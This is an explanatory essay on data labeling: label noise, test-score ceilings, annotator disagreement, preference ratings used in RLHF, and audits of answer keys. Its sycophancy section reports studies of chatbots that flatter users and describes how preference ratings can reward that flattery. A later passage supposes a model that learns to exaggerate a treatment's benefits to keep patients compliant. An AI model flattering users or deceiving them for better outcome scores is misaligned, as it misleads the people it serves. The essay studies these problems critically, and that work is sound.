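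A model that learns from many labels does something like this averaging across similar items. For example, *Who Said What* (2017) trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits after replacing 80% of the training labels with a randomly chosen wrong digit. Tested against the true labels, the network misread only 8.23% of the test images, compared with 1.01% for a network trained on correct labels. It could still learn the right digit because the wrong labels were spread over the nine other digits. About 20% of the images of a 7 were still labeled 7, while each wrong digit appeared on only about 9%, so 7 was still the most common label. If 80% of the 7s had instead been labeled 1, the network would have learned to label 7s as 1s.

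In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in language models. They invented facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each got a random 20% of the facts right. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text from 100 of these experts. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it got more than 80% of the facts right. When it sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Most of the improvement therefore came from picking the most common answer, which is in effect a majority vote.

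Real people's errors are less random than this. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) reports that networks tolerate evenly spread label noise better than noise that favors particular wrong answers, and suggests that hand labeling produces noise closer to the second kind. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that people who sort email by hand get 3% to 7% of messages wrong, and that the best spam filters make fewer errors than this, even when they learn from those people's labels. But the paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people's natural mistakes damaged filters more than artificial noise did.

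A model can sometimes answer correctly despite a shared misconception if the people who know better also write more on the subject. In a second experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert a specialty and varied how much the experts wrote about other subjects. When the experts wrote mostly about their specialties, the model could answer accurately even though each expert knew only 10%, or even 1%, of the facts. The correct answer was then the most common one in the training text on each subject, even if most experts would have answered incorrectly if asked. A developer who assigns every item to randomly chosen labelers loses this advantage.

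Replacing the people with several AI judges doesn't remove shared errors either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine language models was worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten at 3.51 independent judges, and finds that using different model families or prompts doesn't eliminate the overlap. A unanimous verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests, and voting can't correct an error that all the judges make.

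### The ceiling on test scores

Labels that are good enough to train a better model may still be too poor to test it. Suppose that each item has two possible answers and that the labels are correct 90% of the time. A model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, l is the accuracy of the labels and the errors are independent, then:

score = a × l + (1 − a) × (1 − l)

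A perfect model scores 90%, because it is marked wrong wherever the label is wrong. A model that is 95% accurate scores 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. A model that has learned to copy the labeler's mistakes as well as the correct labels scores 100%, although it is only 90% accurate. The table adds two cases in which the errors are not independent.

| Model (illustration) | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
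|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Errors independent of the labeler's | 95% | 86% |
| Wrong only where the labeler is also wrong | 95% | 95% |
| Never wrong where the labeler is wrong | 95% | 85% |
| Copy of the labeler | 90% | 100% |

If the developer knows how accurate the labels are and has reason to think the errors are independent, she can work backward from a score of 86% to a true accuracy of 95%. This takes more data than it would with perfect labels. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisy labels are worth one perfect label, which is about four in this example. If the errors may be dependent, Lam and Stork can only give upper and lower bounds for the true error rate, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't narrow the range.

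Cormack and Kołcz describe the same problem for spam filters. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter can score better. They suggest replacing users' labels with the combined outputs of many filters, which gave them considerably more precise measurements. But the combined labels are wrong wherever most of the filters are wrong, so they still need to be checked against some carefully verified messages.

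Models learn labelers' mistakes in practice. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined wrongly labeled items in ten standard test sets and found that higher-capacity models matched the original labels more often than simpler models did, but matched the corrected labels less often.

The ceiling set by label errors doesn't matter much for a model far below it. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. Judging from 197 clips that one person checked by ear, about 97.1% of its labels are correct. The best model scored 86.13%, so better labels wouldn't have changed the result much. The checker also made mistakes on three clips, which were found because all seven original labelers disagreed with the checker in the same direction.

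All of this assumes that the target is something other than the labels. The copy's score of 100% is misleading if the labels are meant to estimate whether a patient has cancer. But if the developer wants to predict what this labeler will write, the copy is perfect, and the model that is right about every patient predicts 10% of the labels incorrectly.

### One true value for everyone, or one for each person

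It would help to have a statistical test for whether people are estimating a single true value. Chew and colleagues propose one, using the later review of the 500 sentence pairs, in which each of the four annotators judged everyone's labels. The test divides the variation in these verdicts among four sources:

log-odds(judge k accepts labeler i's label for item j) = α + item(j) + labeler(i) + judge(k) + pair(i, k)

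The first term after the constant α reflects how confusing an item is for everyone. The next two terms reflect how acceptable a labeler's work generally is and how lenient a judge is. The pair term is large when two annotators accept each other's labels more often than expected from their general habits. If each item has one true value, the item term should vary much more than the others, because disagreement would come mainly from items that everyone finds hard. If each person instead has their own true value for an item, the labeler and pair terms should vary much more than the item term.

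The 7,710 verdicts fit neither pattern well. The variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labelers, and a typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance. Items did not account for most of the variance, but the labeler and pair variances were far below the item variance. Chew and colleagues still think that individual truths describe the task better, because the differences between judges and between pairs were stable. The judge variance supports this only weakly, because a strict judge may demand better explanations without reading the sentences differently.

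Their other analyses show how much the answer depends on the definition of an error. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, items accounted for most of the variation (a variance of 0.55, compared with 0.09 for labelers). When they counted labels that the labeler later rejected, the item variance was close to zero and the labeler variance was 1.41. Some labelers rejected their own labels much more often than others did, and the item made little difference. They also report a small variance of 0.05 between two "trials", but these were two ways of scoring the same label, so this is weak evidence about tiredness or distraction.

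These estimates are rough because they come from only four annotators and one task. Chew and colleagues add that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same instructions, and that a group with a distinctive view may be experts among novices. They offer the test as evidence about the kind of truth involved, not as proof.

Even when the same pairs of labelers consistently disagree, this doesn't show that a label defines its target, since some dietitians may always count the cooking oil and others always forget it. The test is more useful for deciding what to do with the labels. Chew and colleagues recommend spending money on clearer items and instructions if there is one shared truth, and otherwise keeping all the answers and recording who gave them.

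### When a model matches her answers better than she does

The same arithmetic has a surprising result for personal preferences. Suppose a diner has a stable preference about each of many foods, which she either likes or doesn't. She reports it correctly 90% of the time and otherwise misreads the question or taps the wrong button. If her slips are independent, her answers on two occasions agree when both are right or both are wrong:

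0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Her *test-retest agreement*, the rate at which she gives the same answer when asked again, is therefore 82%. A model that has learned her true preferences matches her report 90% of the time, so it predicts her next answer better than her last answer does.

The example assumes that her preferences are the target. The model has become a better record of them than one hurried answer is, but it is accurate only because it has learned them, and it doesn't determine what she likes. If she came to like anchovies tomorrow, the model would be wrong about anchovies, and changing its output wouldn't change her taste.

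The same numbers could occur even if she made no mistakes. Suppose she always reports her taste correctly, but her taste varies. On 90% of days she feels about a food the way she usually does, and on the other 10% she feels the opposite. Two of her answers, given on unrelated days, again agree 82% of the time, and a model that always predicts her usual taste again matches 90% of her reports. But now the model is wrong whenever the two disagree. The match rates are the same in both situations, so to tell them apart, one could show her the answers that differ from the prediction and ask whether she meant them, much as the annotators of the sentence pairs reviewed their own labels.

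Consistency isn't a sign of authority either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that language models used as judges are more consistent with themselves than human experts are, and far more so than crowd workers. But a judge that gave every item the same rating would also be perfectly consistent. Repeated answers from one model may also add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth only between one and two independent ratings.

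### What it is worth to ask

If a model predicts a person's answer well, is it still worth asking her? Suppose a friend wants to take the diner to a concert, and a model predicts with 98% accuracy whether she will want to go. A wrong guess costs the equivalent of $50, either because the ticket goes to waste or because she misses a concert she would have enjoyed. If the friend relies on the prediction, his expected loss is 2% of $50. If he asks and she answers correctly, he loses nothing. The difference between the two is the value of asking:

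value of asking = chance of a wrong prediction × cost of a wrong prediction

That comes to $1, which may not justify a phone call. With a model that is 90% accurate, it would be $5. Her answer has the same authority in both cases, because if she considers the concert and doesn't want to go, the prediction was wrong. But the friend learns much less from her answer when he could already guess it. A target-defining label can therefore lose most of its informational value without losing any authority.

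The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that she answers correctly. Suppose she replies to a text message in a hurry and, as with the foods, gets her own preference wrong 10% of the time. The model predicts that she wants to go and she texts back "no". If the two make their errors independently, there is still about an 84% chance that she wants to go, so someone who cared only about the odds would ignore her reply, and asking would have been worth nothing. If she says no a second time and her slips are independent, the chance falls to 38%. The sensible response to a surprising "no" is therefore to check that she meant it. (The formula also puts no price on permission.)

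Asking becomes valuable again when the model is more likely to be wrong, as it may be about a new option. If the concert is of a kind she has never heard and the model is only 70% accurate about it, asking is worth up to $15. She may not know whether she will enjoy it either. Her answer beforehand is then partly a forecast, and her reaction after the first half hour is the better label.

Preferences also change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she has reversed her opinion of this kind of music since the model last received information about her. The model's accuracy then falls from 98% to about 88%, and the value of asking her rises to $5.80. The friend can't detect the change from the model's past accuracy, so someone has to keep asking her now and then, even when each answer is worth only $1 for that evening, to check whether the model is still 98% accurate.

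A high average accuracy can hide errors in rare cases. Suppose the model gets two of 100 invitations wrong. If both mistakes are among five unusual evenings, such as those in the week after a bereavement, asking is worth $20 on each of those five and nothing on the other 95. The friend can skip the other 95 phone calls only if he can tell in advance which evenings are unusual. The model's confidence helps him only if it tends to be low when the model is wrong. Asking is also worth more when the stakes are unusually high. With the same 98% accuracy, it is worth $1,000 when a wrong guess would cost $50,000.

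## Experiments with annotators: judging rules and rating chatbot answers

Unlike the diner whose friend phones about the concert, annotators often don't know what the developer is asking or will do with their answers. They get a batch of items and a page of instructions, and small differences in those instructions can change which target their labels describe.

### Describing an item or judging it

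Suppose a school wants software that checks photographs of lunches against its meal policy, which rules out high-sugar meals. A developer could pay people to mark which meals are high in sugar, train a model on those labels, and add a line of code that turns "high in sugar" into "breaks the policy". In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method gives the same verdicts as asking people directly whether a meal breaks the policy.

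They invented four codes, each with three forbidden features. An item broke the code if it had any of them.

| Code | Items | Forbidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school dress code) | Photographs of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal (school meal policy) | Photographs of food | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
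| Pet (apartment building rules) | Photographs of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comment (online forum guidelines) | Short texts | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

Each code came with 2,000 items. One group of Mechanical Turk workers never saw the code and only said whether each of the three features was present. Balagopalan and colleagues counted a yes to any feature as a violation. A second group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Each item received labels from 20 people in each group, which gave 40,000 judgments per group for each code. Nobody worked in both groups for the same code.

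The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. People who judged violations usually found fewer of them than the other group did. If gaps in opposite directions cancel out, the average gap was still 15 to 20 points for meals and pets, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Balagopalan and colleagues had picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller for a random set of meals.

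They also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals for which the people describing features disagreed substantially. The groups differed significantly on only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the usual 5% level can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so this result doesn't show that the question changed the verdict on any particular comment. The evidence that it affected verdicts on comments is the average over all 2,000. However, a test with only 20 answers from each group misses many real differences.

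Part of the gap might come from the counting method, because a labeler who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If she does so 10% of the time for each feature, and her mistakes are independent, she will produce a false violation on about 27% of harmless items. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the people who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 features as present less often. Asking for the features before the verdict made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it broke it.

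Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the second group answered differently because it knew more about the situation. They gave a third group the feature questions along with some context, for example that the question was whether the meals were "healthy and wholesome". This group's answers still differed significantly from the verdicts under all four codes. For meals and pets, they did not differ significantly from the answers of people who had no context. For comments, the context widened the gap, raising the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

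Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging whether an item breaks a rule give it the benefit of the doubt. If they wrongly say that a dog breaks the rules, its owner might lose an apartment, whereas wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. This is plausible, but it is only an interpretation of the gap.

The gap also appeared in trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's verdicts on new items. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often classified acceptable items as violations. They lost about as much accuracy as models do when 20% to 40% label noise is added or 50% to 95% of the training data is removed. On the comments, switching to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, though the comment results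 varied a lot between training runs.

### Accurate labels of the wrong target

A laboratory could establish that a bowl of cereal contains 24 grams of sugar. Even a more precise measurement wouldn't settle whether 24 grams is "high", which the policy doesn't define, or whether the school should refuse a borderline bowl.

Collecting more labels doesn't help either, because averaging can't remove an error that the labelers share. Here, that error is the gap between the percentage of people who would say a meal has a forbidden feature and the percentage who would say it breaks the policy. The labels would become more stable, and the developer might take this as a sign that they were correct.

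Balagopalan and colleagues treat the verdicts as the correct answers because the systems they have in mind are meant to reproduce human judgment. This makes sense for the experiment, but workers on Mechanical Turk have no authority over a school's lunches. For a real school, their verdicts would only be estimates of how the principal or the parents would apply the policy. The school might consider the workers' leniency a mistake, since nobody should approve a doubtful meal if a pupil has a severe nut allergy. Balagopalan and colleagues expect such judgments to vary between groups, places and periods, and they leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to start with a verdict.

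### A written standard or the annotator's own view

In 2022 Paul Röttger and colleagues drew a related distinction, which Balagopalan and colleagues discuss. A developer who wants hate speech labels can ask annotators to apply a written standard, such as a platform's content guidelines, or to say what they themselves consider hateful. Röttger and colleagues think the choice should depend on what the developer will use the model for.

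If annotators apply a standard, each label estimates what the standard implies. The platform can point to a sentence in the guidelines and tell an annotator that she is wrong. If ten annotators split six to four, either someone has misread the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear and the platform can rewrite them. If annotators give their own views instead, the platform can correct them only for misreading the comment, and a six-to-four split is a small sample of how opinion divides. A company doesn't need its annotators' personal opinions to enforce one policy consistently, but if it wants to know how a community reacts to a word, training the annotators until they agree would destroy that information.

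The problem with the school lunches remains even when annotators have a written standard. An annotator can decide that a comment fits the guidelines' description of an insult without deciding that the platform should delete it, so a platform that wants deletion decisions has to ask annotators for them. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore count both of Röttger's instructions as requests for a description.

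Many developers settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, and Fleisig and colleagues argue against doing this automatically. They point out that people confuse statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but she isn't necessarily prejudiced. She may belong to the group that a comment attacks and recognize an insult that the others missed. The average label may then reflect prejudice, and a majority vote discards hers. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which combined labels agreed disproportionately with those of white annotators.

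There are two reasons to keep this annotator's label. If she understands the comment better than the others, her label is better evidence of what it means and should count for more than theirs. Her label should count once, like everyone else's, if the target is how readers react. A dataset that keeps all the labels allows both uses, but the developer still has to choose between them.

Keeping every label means keeping some from people who clicked at random. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. To catch careless annotators, developers can include control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, or check how quickly people answered. Sorting annotators by demographic group helps only sometimes. In one study of hate speech, race helped predict who would disagree, but gender and education did not. Even when annotators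 disagree, a platform must eventually delete a comment or leave it up. Most research that preserves disagreement still scores its models against the majority vote, so the minority's labels are used in training but not in evaluation.

### One comparison, four questions

Chatbot developers often collect *preference ratings*, in which a person says which of two answers is better. They use the ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts human ratings, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

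Suppose the diner asks a chatbot for a quick fish supper with no nuts and under 600 kilocalories. Answer A is curt, but it gives a correct calorie count and warns her to check the packaging for traces of nuts. Answer B is friendlier and suggests a recipe she likes better, but it lists the meal at 590 kilocalories when it has 750, and leaves out the nut warning, which the chatbot company's policy requires. Which answer is better?

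| Part of the comparison | What settles it | A rating by the diner | A rating by a hired annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the energy figure right? | Weighed ingredients and food tables | Estimate | Estimate |
| Does the recipe suit her? | Her considered answer | Defines the target | Estimate |
| Is the tone pleasant? | Her reaction, or the reactions of users in general | Defines the target for her; one response among many for the group | Estimate for her; one response among many if the annotator is also a user |
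| Does it comply with the policy? | The company's policy and whoever interprets it | Estimate | Estimate, unless the company gives her the final say |

Some of these rows could be split further. For example, how long the recipe takes is a fact, but only the diner can say whether that is quick enough for her tonight.

A single choice of A or B doesn't show why the annotator made it. One annotator may choose B because she believes the energy figure, and another because she likes the tone. If somebody later discovers that the figure is wrong, only the first label needs correcting. But the dataset records both labels as B, so it doesn't show which one to correct.

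Combined labels can even favor an answer that no annotator would choose if they knew about its errors. Suppose 100 annotators compare answer A with answer B, which is friendlier but contains a wrong figure. All of them think accuracy matters more than tone, but only 40 notice the error and choose A. The other 60 think both answers' figures are correct and choose B for its tone. The labels favor B by 60 to 40, so the reward model learns to score B higher. If the developer had checked the figures first and told the annotators about the error, all 100 would have chosen A. The annotators could judge how much accuracy matters relative to tone, even though most of them failed to detect the error.

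Somebody also has to decide how much friendliness can make up for a small mistake about calories. Measurement can't settle this, so users or the people who set the policy should decide. When annotators give a single score, they make this decision without knowing it, and the result depends on which mistakes they happened to see.

Developers can ask about each part separately, but the answers may still be correlated. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a continuing study in which people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models, compare them on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and then name an overall winner. A single statistical factor explains 65% of the variation in the five answers. Prolific, which sells human data to AI developers, calls this a halo effect, in which people who like one model rate it higher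 on everything. Some of the correlation may reflect real differences between the models, since a better model could easily be better in several ways. In about 17% of the votes for a clear winner, people favored the losing model on at least one of the four dimensions, which a question about the overall winner alone would not have revealed.

The rating format also affects people's judgments. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) used 720 conversations, each with two possible answers. They asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to score each answer from 1 to 5 for "quality", which they deliberately left undefined, and on another occasion to choose the better answer of each pair. A person's direct choice (A, B or neither) matched the one implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. Two different people using the same format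 agreed almost as often, 54% to 59% of the time.

Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format. People reversed their choice completely in only about 12% of cases. Still, few of the conversations that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. Seeing two answers side by side may draw attention to differences that a reader would hardly notice in either answer alone.

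### When there is no preference to report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no views about the answers they rate, although everything above assumes that they do. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers. They seemed to have no opinion and to answer because they were asked.

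Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a *non-attitude*. They distinguish it from a *constructed preference*, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from a *measurement artifact*, which comes from a flawed task or careless reading. A *genuine preference* tends to stay the same over time and under different wordings, and it predicts what the person does.

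A non-attitude has no considered answer behind it, even though it looks like a target-defining label. A constructed preference is harder to classify. If a diner makes up her mind as she orders, her decision is enough for the waiter, who only needs tonight's order. But a developer wants to learn from one rating how to answer thousands of other questions, and a preference that depended on the wording of one question may not show how to answer the others.

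Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored nearly the same exchange twice. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, and in 44 of these the prompt, answer and model were identical. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

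The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases. They also identified non-attitudes largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like went into that category. A bored annotator who moved the slider carelessly could have produced the same inconsistency.

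In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar requests, and one researcher judged how the requests in each pair compared. In three pairs, the requests seemed to differ only in wording, but a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In the other four pairs, one request seemed clearly worse, but people rated the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

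The average rating also differed between the two reactor requests. It was about 80 for the version that mentioned ignoring alarms and about 65 for the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdowns, which may have sounded less worrying. The wording therefore affected the group, not just one careless person. By contrast, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2, and only 5% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

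This fits a concession by Ghafouri and colleagues that many rating tasks probably capture stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They worry more about unfamiliar questions and questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

### Does removing inconsistent annotators help?

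Ghafouri and colleagues report that, for 18.6% of requests in PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings. They then drew groups of five annotators and took each group's majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful.

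When only the more consistent half of the annotators took part, 17 verdicts flipped compared with groups drawn from all annotators, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Random groups of five would also disagree on some requests near the middle of the scale, so inconsistency may not have caused every flip.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The abstract reports that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but if both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

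It isn't clear that this filtering would improve the labels. An annotator who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a graphic one has high variance within that theme, but she may be paying closer attention than someone who gives both 90. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that inconsistency isn't neutral noise here, since inconsistent annotators also tend to rate more leniently. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

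Consistency also can't show whether annotators understand a question the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative, another who takes it to mean comforting and a third who takes it to mean practical. Each could rate consistently and have a genuine preference, but the average of their ratings would describe none of their preferences. To find such differences, researchers need to interview annotators or compare how different groups use the scale.

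Repeating questions is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a batch of 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. A developer could then discuss any changed answers with the annotators before deciding whose labels to drop.

### When people approve of flattery

People can also genuinely prefer an answer that misleads them. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, agree with them or avoid challenging them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic model about 9% higher in quality than those of a less sycophantic one. The result was the same whether they read about a hypothetical situation or talked to the model.

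In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When they chose which one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but not significantly more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice the most objective. The choices seem to be good evidence of which assistant people enjoyed talking to, but a developer who used them to measure good advice would be training on the wrong target.

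The effect is smaller in large collections of ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three such datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, as when a user correctly says that her supper has too many calories. The paper concludes that preference data does not uniformly teach flattery, although it can reward agreement in particular situations.

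Prolific's figures are consistent with this. It used an AI judge to score how sycophantic each answer was and how well it achieved the user's goal. After adjusting for the models' overall strength, an answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.12 times the odds of winning, which means it would win an otherwise even contest about 53% of the time. An answer that was one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal would win 56% of the time. Longer answers were slightly less likely to win.

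A 3-point advantage may still matter, because training pushes a chatbot toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Without the adjustment for overall strength, the odds ratio for sycophancy was 1.33, so a reward model trained on the pooled votes could score flattery too highly. Prolific also expects flattery to decide more contests as models become more alike in substance, though it has so far found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic. These findings depend on the AI judge recognizing flattery, which is difficult when there is no correct answer to compare with.

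People don't like every kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people associate an excited manner with good qualities in an assistant, but not an obsequious one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism. A developer can therefore let users decide how warm a chatbot should be without letting them decide whether its claims are true.

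### Checking facts outside the ratings

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose removing factual accuracy from the ratings and measuring it with forecasting scores and calibration tests instead. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims to which it gives an 80% probability turn out to be true. Where possible, Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its results, so a business plan would count as good if the business survived. They would leave language, style and many choices between competing values to users.

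They argue that people say they want accuracy but often reward answers that match their existing beliefs. They also think that non-expert annotators take fluency, confidence and length as signs of quality. Prolific's result doesn't support the claim about length, at least for ordinary users. But a polished answer with a wrong figure could still deceive most annotators, whatever its length. Another remedy is to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider this an improvement but object that it still makes accuracy depend on preferences.

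One criticism of the proposal is that companies may reject it because users will leave for a more agreeable chatbot. Kazeev and Phan answer that companies already treat sycophancy as a defect, although this doesn't show that customers will reward them for removing it. Another criticism is that combining many people's preferences is more democratic than letting experts set the standard. Kazeev and Phan reply that a majority can be mistaken, and that in practice the annotators are whoever happened to be sampled within the budget. This reply is convincing for the energy content of a meal, which nobody needs to vote on, but less so for policies, where people may reasonably want a say even if they would choose badly.

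Another criticism is that Kazeev and Phan present accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness as neutral when they are the values of a particular culture. They admit that their defense belongs to a tradition, but they say each of these goals has a benchmark outside people's preferences. This is clearest for accuracy and much less clear for competence, because one could judge advice about education by later earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal should determine the measure. If so, a label that defines the target is still necessary, but the user gives it once, before anybody scores the advice.

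Kazeev and Phan recognize that a model trained only on patients' health outcomes might learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits, because this keeps patients taking it. They therefore want honesty to be a fixed limit on what the model may do, even when a lie would lead to better health.

For the fish supper, a developer could follow the proposal by checking both energy figures against food tables, showing the annotators the results, and asking the diner only which recipe and tone she prefers. People also compile the tables and answer keys used in such checks, so these need checking too.

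## Factual labels: what audits and independent checks show

In 2026, as models' test scores approached the limit set by label errors, researchers re-examined several well-known answer keys. They often used disagreements between models and the key to choose which answers to recheck.

### Correcting a test of word meanings

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which meaning a word has in context, such as whether "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth" means the research or the published report. In the standard English test, a model chooses among the senses listed in WordNet, a large dictionary database, and scores a point if it picks the same sense as the human annotators. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, checked a 4,917-item version of this test whose labels other researchers had already corrected in 2022.

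Expert review of every item would have cost too much, so eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first answered all the items, and an item was flagged if at least six variants disagreed with its label. Three professional lexicographers (dictionary writers) then independently reviewed the 363 flagged items. They didn't know the existing label or any model's answer, but the review screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the automated systems had found plausible, which may have influenced them.

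A sense became the new label if at least two lexicographers chose it. The lexicographers replaced 211 labels and confirmed 96. In the sentence about the microbe, the old label was the "research" sense, but all three chose the "report" sense, and the text goes on to mention the report. Philippov and colleagues removed the other 56 items because at least two lexicographers found no suitable sense or all three chose different ones. One of these items was a remark that "it would be helpful if our political leaders were mute". WordNet's only sense for the adjective "mute" was an inability to speak caused by hereditary deafness, so none of the available senses was correct.

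The table shows how four systems scored before and after the corrections. Each system's answers are the same in all three columns. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are general-purpose language models, while the other two are smaller systems built for this task.

| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
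| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH scored higher than both language models on the original labels, but it scores about ten points lower than they do on the latest ones. The 2026 correction alone changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

GPT-5.5 had an advantage because the lexicographers could change a label only if GPT-5.5 had disputed it. Any mistake it shared with the annotators stayed in the answer key. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection and still gained 3.3 points from the 2026 correction, so the new labels don't just reflect GPT-5.5's tendencies. But models from different companies make the same mistakes. For example, all three lexicographers took "negotiation" in "negotiation text" to mean the activity of negotiating, while GPT-5.5, Claude and Google's Gemini all chose the sense "a discussion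 intended to produce an agreement".

Models from five other families unanimously disagreed with only 16 of the 4,554 labels that no lexicographer reviewed. This suggests that few of those labels have errors that models can detect, but the check would miss errors that the models share with the annotators. Philippov and colleagues accept that finding an error rate for the whole test would require an expert review of a random sample, which they haven't done.

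The experts often disagreed too, with all three choosing the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 suspects. In one item, a court had found no evidence that passion drove a jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" (grounds for belief), and one chose the legal sense. When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that they regarded as the same concept, three-way agreement rose to 63.1%. They made this grouping themselves for a learners' dictionary, but three public groupings also raised agreement.

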